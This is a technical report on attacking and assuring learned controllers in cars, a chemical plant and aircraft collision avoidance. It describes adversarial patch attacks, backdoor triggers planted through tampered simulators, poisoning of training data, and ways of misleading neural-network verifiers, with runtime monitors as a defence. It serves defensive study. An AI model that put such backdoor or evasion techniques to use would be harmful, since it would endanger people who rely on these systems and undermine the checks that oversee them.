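A printed pattern can stop a detector from finding a pedestrian. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a trial in which a person stood in front of a moving car with a sheet of A4 paper on their chest. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but failed completely when it carried a printed pattern. The trial measured only the detector's output, whereas a complete vehicle may combine several sensors, use earlier images and apply further rules before it acts.

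Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested sticker attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from top-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published methods of using stickers to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from recognition systems, designed the stickers on publicly available networks, and drove the cars past the signs at 5 mph on a rooftop car park. They ran each of the 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker three times. Two combinations, both against the same car's stop sign recognition, worked every time, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers for patterns transferred from one network to another.

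Part of the explanation is that the cars remember signs. In three of the four models, a sign that was visible for one second stayed in memory for at least a minute after the testers had hidden it, until the car passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. Suppose there are ten such moments and an attack succeeds at each with probability 0.9, independently. It hides the sign for the whole approach with probability

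0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

A false sign has to be detected only once for the attack to succeed. If the probability of detection is 0.1 at each of ten independent moments, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. Wang and colleagues found that some hiding attacks with published success rates of about 50 to 90 per cent dropped to 6.6 per cent or less once they took into account the car's memory of signs it had already detected.

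SMIRK brakes as soon as it accepts a detection, so a pattern that hides a pedestrian from the detector must work in every image. But beyond 10 metres, if the familiarity check rejects the pedestrian in the first image where the detector finds them, SMIRK will not brake later. It is therefore easier to prevent braking with a pattern that makes the wearer look unfamiliar than with one that hides the wearer from the detector.

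Wang and colleagues recorded what each car displayed to the driver, not whether it braked. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) measured the behaviour of a complete driving system, though only in the CARLA simulator. The system, SimLingo, uses a language model to interpret camera images and turns the result into driving commands. Simulated pedestrians wore shirts with a flower print that concealed a pattern meant to make the network detect a stop sign. In some runs, two pedestrians each wore part of the print. An attack counted as successful if the car stopped completely because it had reported a stop sign.

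| Pedestrians and shirts | Full stops, standing still | Full stops, walking alongside the car |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, concealed pattern | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Two pedestrians, concealed pattern | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Two pedestrians, plain flower print | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Two pedestrians, ordinary shirts | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues conclude that an attack affects the whole vehicle only if the misleading signal lasts long enough. The results for two walking pedestrians suggest that the concealed pattern added little. On the detector used to design it, the pattern worked in 33 per cent of images, compared with 0.7 per cent for the plain flower. In the complete system, the difference was five stops against three. If both prints were equally effective, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about two out of three experiments.

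The false stops correspond to SMIRK's ghost braking, not to a missed pedestrian. But SimLingo also reported pedestrians less often. It averaged 4.6 reports per run with ordinary shirts, 1.6 with the concealed pattern and 0.9 with the plain flower. A flower print that anyone might wear innocently therefore had effects similar to those of the deliberate attack, which is a strong reason to have one team test both.

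*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of test methods that involved industry engineers, notes that ordinary clothing can blend into the background and cause a system to miss part or all of a pedestrian. It recommends simulated tests with adversarial patterns on clothing. The engineers were more sceptical about attacks that change individual pixels throughout a video, because it is unclear whether a real camera would receive such images.

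### Safety cases for cars that follow spoken or written instructions

SimLingo belongs to a newer class of driving systems built on vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and produce driving commands and explanations. A passenger can tell such a car to overtake or turn round. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) states that AMLAS and similar methods do not specifically address the hazards of these instructions. It presents a method, RAISE, that adds reusable argument patterns for these hazards, and applies the patterns to SimLingo.

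RAISE begins with a hazard analysis like the one in ISO 26262. The analyst combines possible malfunctions with nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and rates the danger of each combination. For example, a car told to reverse might obey while someone is standing behind it. RAISE also requires a list of safe events, which describe what should happen when the instruction is harmless. Without them, a car that refused every instruction, and so never moved, would satisfy the argument. Two argument patterns then support the claims that the car rejects dangerous instructions and accepts adequate ones.

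The pattern for rejection also helps with co-assurance, although Yu and colleagues present it as a safety measure. It is based on an instruction's effect in the current situation, so the same argument can cover a careless passenger and a malicious one. Images are harder to assess this way because the car has to interpret an image before it can tell what is dangerous. The SimLingo case includes the goal that the system processes camera information properly. The flower-shirt experiment, which used the same driving system and simulator, is evidence against that goal. Anyone who maintains the case should narrow the goal or add a safeguard that does not depend on the camera.

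A car maker may also have little control over the language model, which another company may have trained. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) distinguishes upstream assurance, by the model's provider, from downstream assurance, by the engineers who build it into a vehicle. It finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and for ISO 21448 incomplete for language models. ISO/PAS 8800, for instance, has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals people intend. Some of the methods that standard suggests involve further training with human feedback, which takes considerable resources, and a car maker may be unable to do this on another company's model.

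According to the same analysis, delay is a pressing problem. SMIRK's recognition component typically takes 22 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 70 km/h travels less than half a metre. If a language model took one second to reach the same decision, the car would travel more than 19 metres before it began to brake.

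## A reinforcement learning controller in a chemical plant

A distillation column changes slowly, so its controller has minutes to act, while a car's controller has a fraction of a second. At a synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a program trained by reinforcement learning has set two valves on such a column since 2022. The owner kept the plant's conventional protection in place around the program. That protection works well against accidents, but several of the usual security measures in IEC 62443 work less well for a controller that learned its behaviour.

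### Two valves on a butadiene column

The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Its liquid level has to stay steady because fluctuations harm the product. The operators also want to heat the column with as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Rain or a sudden drop in temperature upsets the balance. Conventional controllers could not manage the two valves involved, so operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes.

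The plant belonged to JSR, whose synthetic rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. In August 2020, JSR and the control system maker Yokogawa began a project to give control of the valves to FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), an algorithm that Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Instead of a deep neural network, FKDPP uses kernels, which are mathematical measures of how similar two situations are. It needs relatively few training trials, but its behaviour still comes from training.

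According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information, where FKDPP learned by trial and error. They then checked the model against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and against live data. They also asked experienced operators whether the model's instructions were satisfactory. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which reports a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials, adds that operators spent six months reviewing the model's recommendations and entering the acceptable ones by hand. If the engineers could not explain the model's behaviour, they trained it further.

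FKDPP then controlled the valves directly for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. No operator took over, and everything the column produced met the standard. The operators were nervous at first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a staff member recalls several phone calls asking whether it was all right to stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways the operators had not thought of. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced the formal adoption of FKDPP after almost a year of operation. By the time of Sakura's talk, it had run for more than four years.

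The companies that sell and use FKDPP report that it coped with outdoor temperature changes of about 40°C and used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. The comparison covers only the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving for the whole plant is smaller. Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's report.

The accounts also disagree about which model was running. The 2023 announcement says the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, but the later customer story says a new, more stable version started in April 2022. If the customer story is right, the 840 hours are evidence about a model that the plant has since replaced. Either way, 840 hours without a failure show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/840 per hour, or about one failure in 12 days. Four years without a failure of one unchanged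 version would lower that bound to about one failure in 16 months, which is still about nine times the maximum rate for SIL 1.

The plant does not need a SIL for FKDPP, because other equipment performs the safety functions. The alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown stayed active. Engineers put rule-based limits on FKDPP's outputs, and operators can switch it off and return to ordinary control. As Sakura put it, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". This arrangement puts FKDPP at usage level C in TR 5469. An attacker could still use FKDPP to disturb the column repeatedly, so that the safety functions have to act more often. The companies' accounts do not mention any test against a deliberate attack.

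### False readings within the normal range

The usual measures in IEC 62443 imply several assumptions. One is that a message is harmless if it comes from the right sensor and contains a plausible value. Authentication confirms the sender, and a range check rejects a liquid level of 300 per cent. Neither check helps if an attacker has altered the sensor's calibration so that it reports 52 per cent when the level is 50.

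A conventional controller would also respond wrongly to that reading, but engineers can calculate the effect. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller sets a valve from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The accumulated error makes it keep moving the valve until the reported level equals the target. If the sensor always reads two points too high, the column's actual level therefore settles two points below the target.

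A learned controller offers no such simple calculation. If the readings o change by a small amount Δo, its actions change by roughly

Δa ≈ J(o) Δo,

where J(o) contains the sensitivity of each valve to each reading. In a PID controller, an engineer chooses the corresponding numbers. In a learned controller they depend on the state of the column, and they may be very large in states that were rare in training. Random sensor noise will seldom coincide with such a state, but an attacker who has a copy of the controller can search for one.

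An attacker may not need a copy of the controller. *On Deep Reinforcement Learning Security for Industrial Internet of Things* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) simulated an industrial controller trained by deep reinforcement learning. The attacker watched the controller's actions, estimated its reward formula from them, and used the estimate to plan attacks. The attacks became more successful as the control model became more accurate, possibly because the reward is easier to infer when the controller acts consistently. If this holds for real plants, improving control may make them somewhat less secure.

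The choice of reward also matters for defence. Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, used reinforcement learning to adjust the settings of conventional controllers while they ran, within fixed bounds. They then attacked the simulated system with false data and with denial of service, which blocks messages. The most resilient controllers had learned from a reward for reducing

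V = e² + λI²,

where e is the current error, I the accumulated error and λ a weight. Two simpler rewards, based only on the current error or its latest change, led to faster training but less robust control.

One of the study's three resilience measures is questionable. It divides the mean squared error after recovery by the error before the attack, subtracts the result from 1 and sets negative values to 0. A controller that returns exactly to its earlier accuracy scores 0, the same as one that never recovers. The ranking of rewards needs to be confirmed with a better measure. The design is still attractive for a plant because engineers can check in advance that the conventional controller is stable at every permitted setting, although rapid switching between settings could cause trouble.

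Anomaly detection is another defence, but attackers can target the detector as well. The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, is a common test case for this research. Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, used its data to test six attacks and five defences on neural networks that diagnose faults. These networks do not control the plant, but deceiving one could hide the effects of an attack on the controller. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, a 2026 review, cites an attack program that learned to evade an intrusion detector completely after about 600 training episodes. That many attempts on a working plant would probably attract attention, so the attacker would need a copy of the detector to practise on.

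Simple limits on the valves are easier to trust. Suppose FKDPP were limited to moving each valve by 3 percentage points every 15 minutes. Moving a valve by 30 points would then take about two and a half hours, which gives operators time to notice, provided they have a reading that the attacker has not falsified. The interlocks need their own sensors for the same reason. In their accounts, the companies do not say whether the column's interlocks have separate sensors.

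### Patches and known-good copies

IEC 62443 treats a vulnerability as a flaw that the supplier can repair. If a learned controller overreacts to a certain combination of readings, there are no faulty lines of code to correct, and each retrained version needs checking again. If ENEOS Materials repeated the six-month review for every security fix, a known weakness would remain unfixed during that time.

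A better short-term remedy for the plant is to switch FKDPP off and let operators set the valves again. This uses more steam but removes the weakness immediately. A driverless truck or a car that depends on its learned component for every movement has no equivalent remedy.

Owners also protect software by comparing the installed file's cryptographic fingerprint with that of the approved copy. This reveals any change since approval, but it does not show that the approved version was sound. Reviewers of a learned controller rely mostly on tests, and an attacker can design a weakness that those tests do not detect.

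Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* with a tampered simulator. The simulator occasionally showed the learning program a hidden trigger and made training go badly unless the program responded with the attacker's chosen action. The attacker did not need to see or change the reward. In three standard simulated movement tasks, the trigger appeared in 1 per cent of training steps, and the trained controllers later responded to it with the attacker's action 92 to 99 per cent of the time. Without the trigger, they behaved normally. Across these tasks and two robot tasks, they earned at most 11 per cent less reward than cleanly trained controllers, and in two of the five they earned more.

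Rathbun and colleagues then transferred two of the controllers to real robots. When the trigger appeared, one robot accelerated into another at a crossing, and the other turned sharply and dropped the ball it was carrying. The evidence for chemical plants is less direct, because the trigger in the three standard tasks was an artificial marker added to the controller's inputs. A plant attacker would have to build a trigger from process readings, such as an unusual combination of temperatures. But if that combination never occurred during the six-month review at Yokkaichi, the operators would have had no chance to find the trigger.

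No existing defence applies directly to this attack, because detection methods need clean training data for comparison and a tampered simulator never produces any. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the developer can inspect. The Yokkaichi project used one from a Yokogawa subsidiary, so Yokogawa could inspect it, but the plant's owner still has to trust Yokogawa. Redundant processors like those that exposed Triton would not help, because they would all run the same compromised model and produce the same output.

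### Plant records as part of the supply chain

Supply chain security in industry focuses mainly on who wrote the code, who reviewed it and which known flaws it contains. Data poisoning alters a learned controller without changing its code.

The clearest results on this come from data-driven control, which builds controllers directly from recorded inputs and outputs, without reinforcement learning or a separate model of the plant. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) gives a method for constructing false records that are guaranteed to produce a destabilising controller. The attacker does not need a model of the plant.

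Could the owner detect such tampering? Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, prove that no program can do so reliably from the records alone if some of them are in unprotected storage. The proof compares two plants that differ in one sensor. In plant A, the sensor measures y₁. In plant B, it measures y₁ + αy₂, where y₂ is the reading of another sensor and α is a fixed number. An attacker at plant B subtracts αy₂ from the stored values, which leaves

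(y₁ + αy₂) − αy₂ = y₁.

The falsified records from plant B are now identical to the genuine records from plant A. A detector that uses only the records must give the same result for both, so it is wrong about one of them, even if it is given the number of sensors the attacker has tampered with.

Unprotected records therefore add nothing to a worst-case guarantee. For example, a designer cannot guarantee that the pressure will stay below a hard limit if the pressure records are unprotected. Shinohara and colleagues propose starting the controller with protected records only. Once the running plant has supplied enough varied measurements, the controller reconstructs the missing records and begins to use all the sensors. This worked in a simulation of an inverted pendulum, but it requires a linear system, live measurements that have not been tampered with, and enough protected sensors to determine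 the system's state.

The proof assumes that the owner knows only what is in the records. A chemical company also has drawings that show what each sensor measures, and it can check the records against the conservation of mass. If they show ten tonnes an hour flowing into a vessel, eight flowing out and a constant level, at least one of those readings is wrong. FKDPP also learned in a simulator built from design information, so falsifying the sensor records alone might have had little effect on it. The attacker would have needed to alter the simulator, the design information or the plant data that engineers used to refine the model. All three need the same protection as the code.

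### The December 2025 guidance for plant owners

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives voluntary advice on using AI in operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries published it, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart. Most of the advice fits the Yokkaichi plant fairly well.

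| Advice | The FKDPP installation |
|---|---|
| Check first whether established technology would meet the need | The companies chose valves that conventional controllers could not manage |
| Test outside production first, then under more realistic conditions | Simulator, past data, live data and six months of human review |
| Limit active control by AI without a human in the loop | FKDPP moves the valves itself, while operators monitor it and can stop it |
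| Provide a way back to conventional automation or manual control | Operators can return to ordinary control |
| Include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in threat models | Not mentioned in the companies' accounts |

The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used" to make safety decisions. They reason that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. It is unclear which other kinds of AI they mean to include. Elsewhere, the guidance mentions small predictive models in local controllers that help to maintain a known safe state, so it does not seem to exclude every learned component from safety-related work. The agencies still insist that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety.

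FKDPP departs most clearly from the advice on human involvement. CISA and its partners warn that problems with active AI control can escalate before operators notice them. An operator could approve a valve movement every 15 minutes, as during the review, but this would lose much of the labour saving. The guidance also suggests using safety thresholds and alternative sensors as points where a human steps in. The plant could therefore require approval only when FKDPP approaches one of its limits or two sensors disagree.

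The agencies also warn that staff may lose the skills to run equipment manually. This is a concern at Yokkaichi because switching FKDPP off in response to a security flaw is sensible only if someone can still balance the column by hand. Regular practice would maintain that skill.

The advice on supply chains is less complete. The agencies recommend that owners ask vendors for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and for information on where its AI models come from. But the minimum contents of this list are the same for AI as for other software, so a vendor could provide them without naming any training data. The agencies refer to a separate G7 paper for possible additions. They also acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office systems.

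### Attackers who use AI

The security levels of IEC 62443 assume that an attacker's resources, skills and motivation rise together, so knowledge of industrial control systems first appears at level 3. That assumption made sense when such knowledge took years to acquire. If an AI model can supply some of it cheaply, an attacker with little funding and only mild motivation may have industrial skills, a combination that none of the levels describes.

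The CISA guidance, which the FBI co-wrote, predicted more AI-enabled attacks on operational technology, and later official warnings suggest that an increase has begun. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026) reports that on 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October.

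These warnings give plant owners good reason to expect more attempts, but they are weak evidence that attackers can now manipulate a chemical process, because a campaign against an infrastructure company may reach only its office network. The intruders at Petro Rabigh had to get from the office network to an engineering workstation and then write software for a particular model of safety controller. Someone attacking FKDPP would need to know how the column responds to its valves. AI may well help with that, but a general rise in attacks does not show that it has helped.

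AI could greatly increase the risk just by making an intruder faster. In the earlier illustration, defenders who expelled an intruder after one month faced a 15 per cent chance that the safety program had already been altered. If AI halves the average time for each of the intruder's two steps, the chance rises to 40 per cent. The defenders can bring it back to 15 per cent by halving their own response time to about two weeks, perhaps with the help of AI.

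For a learned controller, it may be more useful to grade attackers by what they can reach. One attacker can falsify a single sensor, another can falsify the interlocks' sensors as well, and a third can alter the simulator before training. An engineer can work out the consequences of each kind of access and choose a defence, such as a separate level sensor or an inspection of the simulator's code, without estimating anyone's skill. The owner still has to judge how likely each kind of access is to decide how much to spend, and should revisit that judgement more often than the plant undergoes scheduled maintenance.

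## A neural network for aircraft collision avoidance: proofs and runtime monitors

SMIRK's developers relied on tests because they considered mathematical proof less mature for a network with millions of weights. Proof is now practical for much smaller networks. One of the most popular test cases is an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which neural networks choose the turns. A proof about these networks holds whether an input is accidental or malicious, but it covers only the specified inputs and property. Larger networks need another safeguard, a runtime monitor that checks each command before the machine carries it out.

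### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. Engineers developed ACAS X as its successor, and ACAS Xu is the variant for aircraft without a pilot on board. Its inputs are the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

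The original design looks up the advisory in a table that engineers calculated in advance. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, report that the table needs more than 2 GB, which is a concern for certified avionics hardware. Engineers therefore trained neural networks to imitate it. They use 45 networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time until loss of separation and five previous advisories. Each network has five inputs, 300 hidden neurons, about 13,000 weights and five output scores, and the lowest score determines the advisory. Together, the networks need less than 3 MB.

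An engineer can in principle check every entry in a table, because the number of entries is finite. A network also produces answers that nobody calculated, for situations between the entries. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that no number of simulations can rule out a fault between the simulated cases.

### The form of a verified property

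A verified property has the form

for every input x in the set X, the output f(x) satisfies P.

In one property that Katz and colleagues checked, X contains the situations in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both travelling at 960 feet per second or more. P requires the network not to advise "clear of conflict". A verifier is a program that either finds an x in X that violates P, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists.

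A verifier can prove properties of the network because each hidden neuron computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Once the verifier has fixed which case applies to each neuron, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case.

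Practical verifiers avoid most of the combinations by calculating bounds first. Take a toy network with one input and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose X is the range from −1 to 1 and P is y ≤ 1.5. Neither hidden neuron can exceed 1, so y is at most 2, a bound too loose to prove P. The verifier therefore splits X at zero. When x ≥ 0, h₂ is 0, and when x ≤ 0, h₁ is 0, so y is at most 1 in both cases, which proves P for all of the infinitely many inputs in X. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough for the bounds to settle the rest.

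### Verification tools from 2017 to 2026

Katz and colleagues used their verifier, Reluplex, to test ten properties, each on between one and 45 of the networks. Researchers still use these properties to compare tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools now solve the complete set.

| | Reluplex, 2017 | Three best tools, 2026 |
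|---|---|---|
| Combinations of property and network | 171 | 186 |
| Proved | 130 | 139 |
| Violated | 36 | 47 |
| Unresolved | 5 | 0 |
| Time | Up to 50 hours for one property on one network | At most 116 seconds for each combination |

One machine can check the 2026 set within six hours, so developers could recheck every written property of all 45 networks overnight after retraining.

A violation is not always a defect. In 2017, 35 of the 36 violations concerned a rule that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, and Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. In the remaining violation, a network disagreed with the table on one input, and the remedy was retraining.

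The competition grew from eight teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 13 tools and 30 sets in 2026. The second-place tool, one of the three that solved all the ACAS Xu problems, came out of two months' work with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Image networks remain much harder. On a set with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights per network, the best tool solved 160 of 200 problems. On another set, whose proposer deliberately included many hard cases, it solved 38 of 60. X is also very small in these problems, typically containing only images in which every pixel is within a tiny amount, such as 2/255 of the brightness range, of its value in a given photograph. A printed pattern in a warehouse aisle changes some pixels far more than that, so such a proof would not cover it.

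Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this lowers its accuracy. One network in the harder set classifies 83.5 per cent of ordinary images correctly, and the verifier can prove that the answer is correct and stable for only 66 per cent.

### Random inputs and chosen inputs

Suppose that a network gives a dangerous advisory on one in a billion of the inputs that occur in ordinary flight. A random input then fails with probability p = 10⁻⁹. The probability of at least one failure in n independent inputs is

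1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ np, as long as np is small.

If the network runs once a second, it fails on average once in 32 years of continuous operation. That is 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, which falls within the SIL 1 band.

An attacker chooses the input instead, and succeeds with probability

(probability of finding a failing input) × (probability of being able to present it),

and p does not appear in this formula. An attacker who can do both succeeds every time, against every aircraft that carries the same network. Even finding the input may be easy. If a computer can run a copy of the network a million times a second, blind guessing finds a failure in about 17 minutes on average. Attackers can usually do better by following the network's sensitivities towards a failure.

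If a proof shows that f(x) satisfies P for every x in X, the probability of a violation is zero whether x comes from ordinary traffic or from an attacker who always presents the same carefully selected input. This removes the need to estimate how often attacks happen, which was the main difficulty with attack-fault trees.

A counterexample from a verifier does not give a safety engineer a failure rate, because the verifier reports a violation whether the network fails on half of all inputs or on one in a billion.

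### Correct advisories that end in a collision

The set X can be very small. In the example with the approaching intruder, it covers about one part in 40 million of the networks' total input range, calculated by multiplying the fractions it covers of each of the five input ranges. One of the ten properties, that a network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, covers the full range. Reluplex ran out of time on this property, but the 2026 tools solved it.

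P can also be much weaker than safety. The two aircraft in the example approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways, whereas a near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet. Reluplex proved that all 42 networks it tested advise some turn in this situation, but the turn comes far too late to prevent a near mid-air collision.

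Whether the aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft respond. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the two together. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They started from every possible near collision and worked backwards one second at a time, looking for a path that began outside the system's range of 60,760 feet. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. They then replayed each dangerous path on the original networks without rounding.

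They found real near collisions in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft flew slowly and started turning as soon as the intruder came into range, but could not get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into danger. The usual measure of a collision avoidance system compares the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulations. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it.

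Bak and Tran also ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch averaged 17 near collisions. With the altitude difference shrinking during the encounter, the average was 0.07, so a developer who ran one batch would have about a 93 per cent chance of seeing none. The backward search still found such cases, including some at speeds that never led to a near collision in 150 million random runs. An attacker who controls the intruder could use the same method. The attacker would only have to fly straight at the right speed and angle, without access to the other aircraft's computer, though outside a simulation they would also have to know that aircraft's course quite precisely.

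Under narrower conditions, Bak and Tran proved that the version with rounded inputs avoids near collisions. The proof took 32 minutes and covers aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, with positions checked once a second. They found a near collision with the original networks at 964 feet per second. The rounded version again behaves like a large lookup table, which could make certification easier in exchange for slightly worse performance.

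Another approach is to build the vehicle's motion into the network that the verifier checks. P can then be the property that a vehicle inside a safe region stays there. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this type, with two to six variables describing the vehicle's state. The best tools solved all 12, proving P in six and finding counterexamples in the other six.

### Verified mathematics and running code

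A verifier normally treats arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds the results. In single-precision arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the computer cannot store 16,777,217. If it does the subtraction first, the result is 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which the processor adds thousands of terms.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit this. They darkened images until a verifier could only just prove that small changes would not alter the network's answer. They then took the permitted image that came closest to changing the answer and adjusted its pixels by random amounts of up to 0.0000002. In 82 of 320 combinations of image and software implementation, the running network misclassified an image that the verifier had proved it would classify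 correctly. The most vulnerable implementation, which was designed for speed, failed in 32 of its 64 cases.

Such an input has to lie extremely close to the boundary between two answers, so rounding error matters more for attacks than for accidents. Reluplex has the same weakness because it uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee its results.

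An attacker who supplies the network can also design it to mislead verifiers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision or order of the calculations and misbehave only on a particular kind of computer. These networks misled every verifier they tested. A plant owner who buys a network together with a proof should therefore ask which hardware and software the proof covers.

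Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger X than necessary guarantees nothing, because the mathematics and the code may differ by more than the margin. They suggest restricting weights and intermediate results to multiples of a fixed step to eliminate rounding errors. Another option is to verify the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test problems in C for this purpose, with networks of up to 170,000 weights, larger than an ACAS Xu network but far smaller than SMIRK's detector.

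Verifiers have bugs too. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, and an unfinished tool made 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a developer can at least run two independently written verifiers and investigate any disagreement.

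### A monitor that checks every command

A runtime monitor does not need a proof about the network. In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, a learned or otherwise unverified controller outputs each action, and a simpler, verified component determines whether it is carried out. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the components: a monitor that watches for an imminent violation, a backup controller, and logic that switches between the two controllers. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, covers the same approach under the name run-time assurance. One example is Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

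*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching rule roughly as follows:

action = the learned action, if the predicted next state is in S
action = the backup action, otherwise.

S contains the recoverable states, from which the backup can still prevent an accident. A truck moving at 4 m/s towards a wall one metre away has not hit anything, but it is no longer recoverable. When the sensors or the prediction are imprecise, the monitor should allow the learned action only if every possible next state is in S.

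Suppose a driverless truck approaches a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 2 m/s², and a laser scanner measures the distance s with an error of up to 0.1 m. At speed v, the truck needs v²/(2 × 2) metres to stop, so a state is recoverable if

s ≥ v²/4.

A neural network proposes an acceleration every half second. In this example, it has failed to detect the obstacle and twice proposes speeding up at 1 m/s².

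| | First decision | Second decision | Second decision, falsified scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 5.00 m | 3.38 m | 3.38 m |
| Measured distance | 5.00 m | 3.38 m | 6.38 m |
| Current speed | 3.0 m/s | 3.5 m/s | 3.5 m/s |
| Speed after half a second | 3.5 m/s | 4.0 m/s | 4.0 m/s |
| Predicted distance, less 0.1 m for error | 3.28 m | 1.40 m | 4.40 m |
| Stopping distance at the new speed | 3.06 m | 4.00 m | 4.00 m |
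| Monitor's decision | Allow | Brake | Allow |

With a working scanner, the monitor allows the first command and rejects the second. The truck brakes from 3.5 m/s and stops about 30 cm from the obstacle.

The backup never runs out of room. If the truck brakes for a time t, it travels vt − t² metres. The stopping distance it still needs falls from v²/4 to

(v − 2t)²/4 = v²/4 − (vt − t²),

which is a reduction of exactly the same amount. Braking therefore leads from one recoverable state to another, and the monitor allows other actions only if they do so too. A truck that starts in a recoverable state stays in one.

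This argument requires no assumptions about the network. It holds whether the network missed a kneeling worker, misclassified a printed pattern, was trained on poisoned data or had a rounding error. It also holds for networks of any size, so a monitor suits camera systems whose networks are still too large for verifiers.

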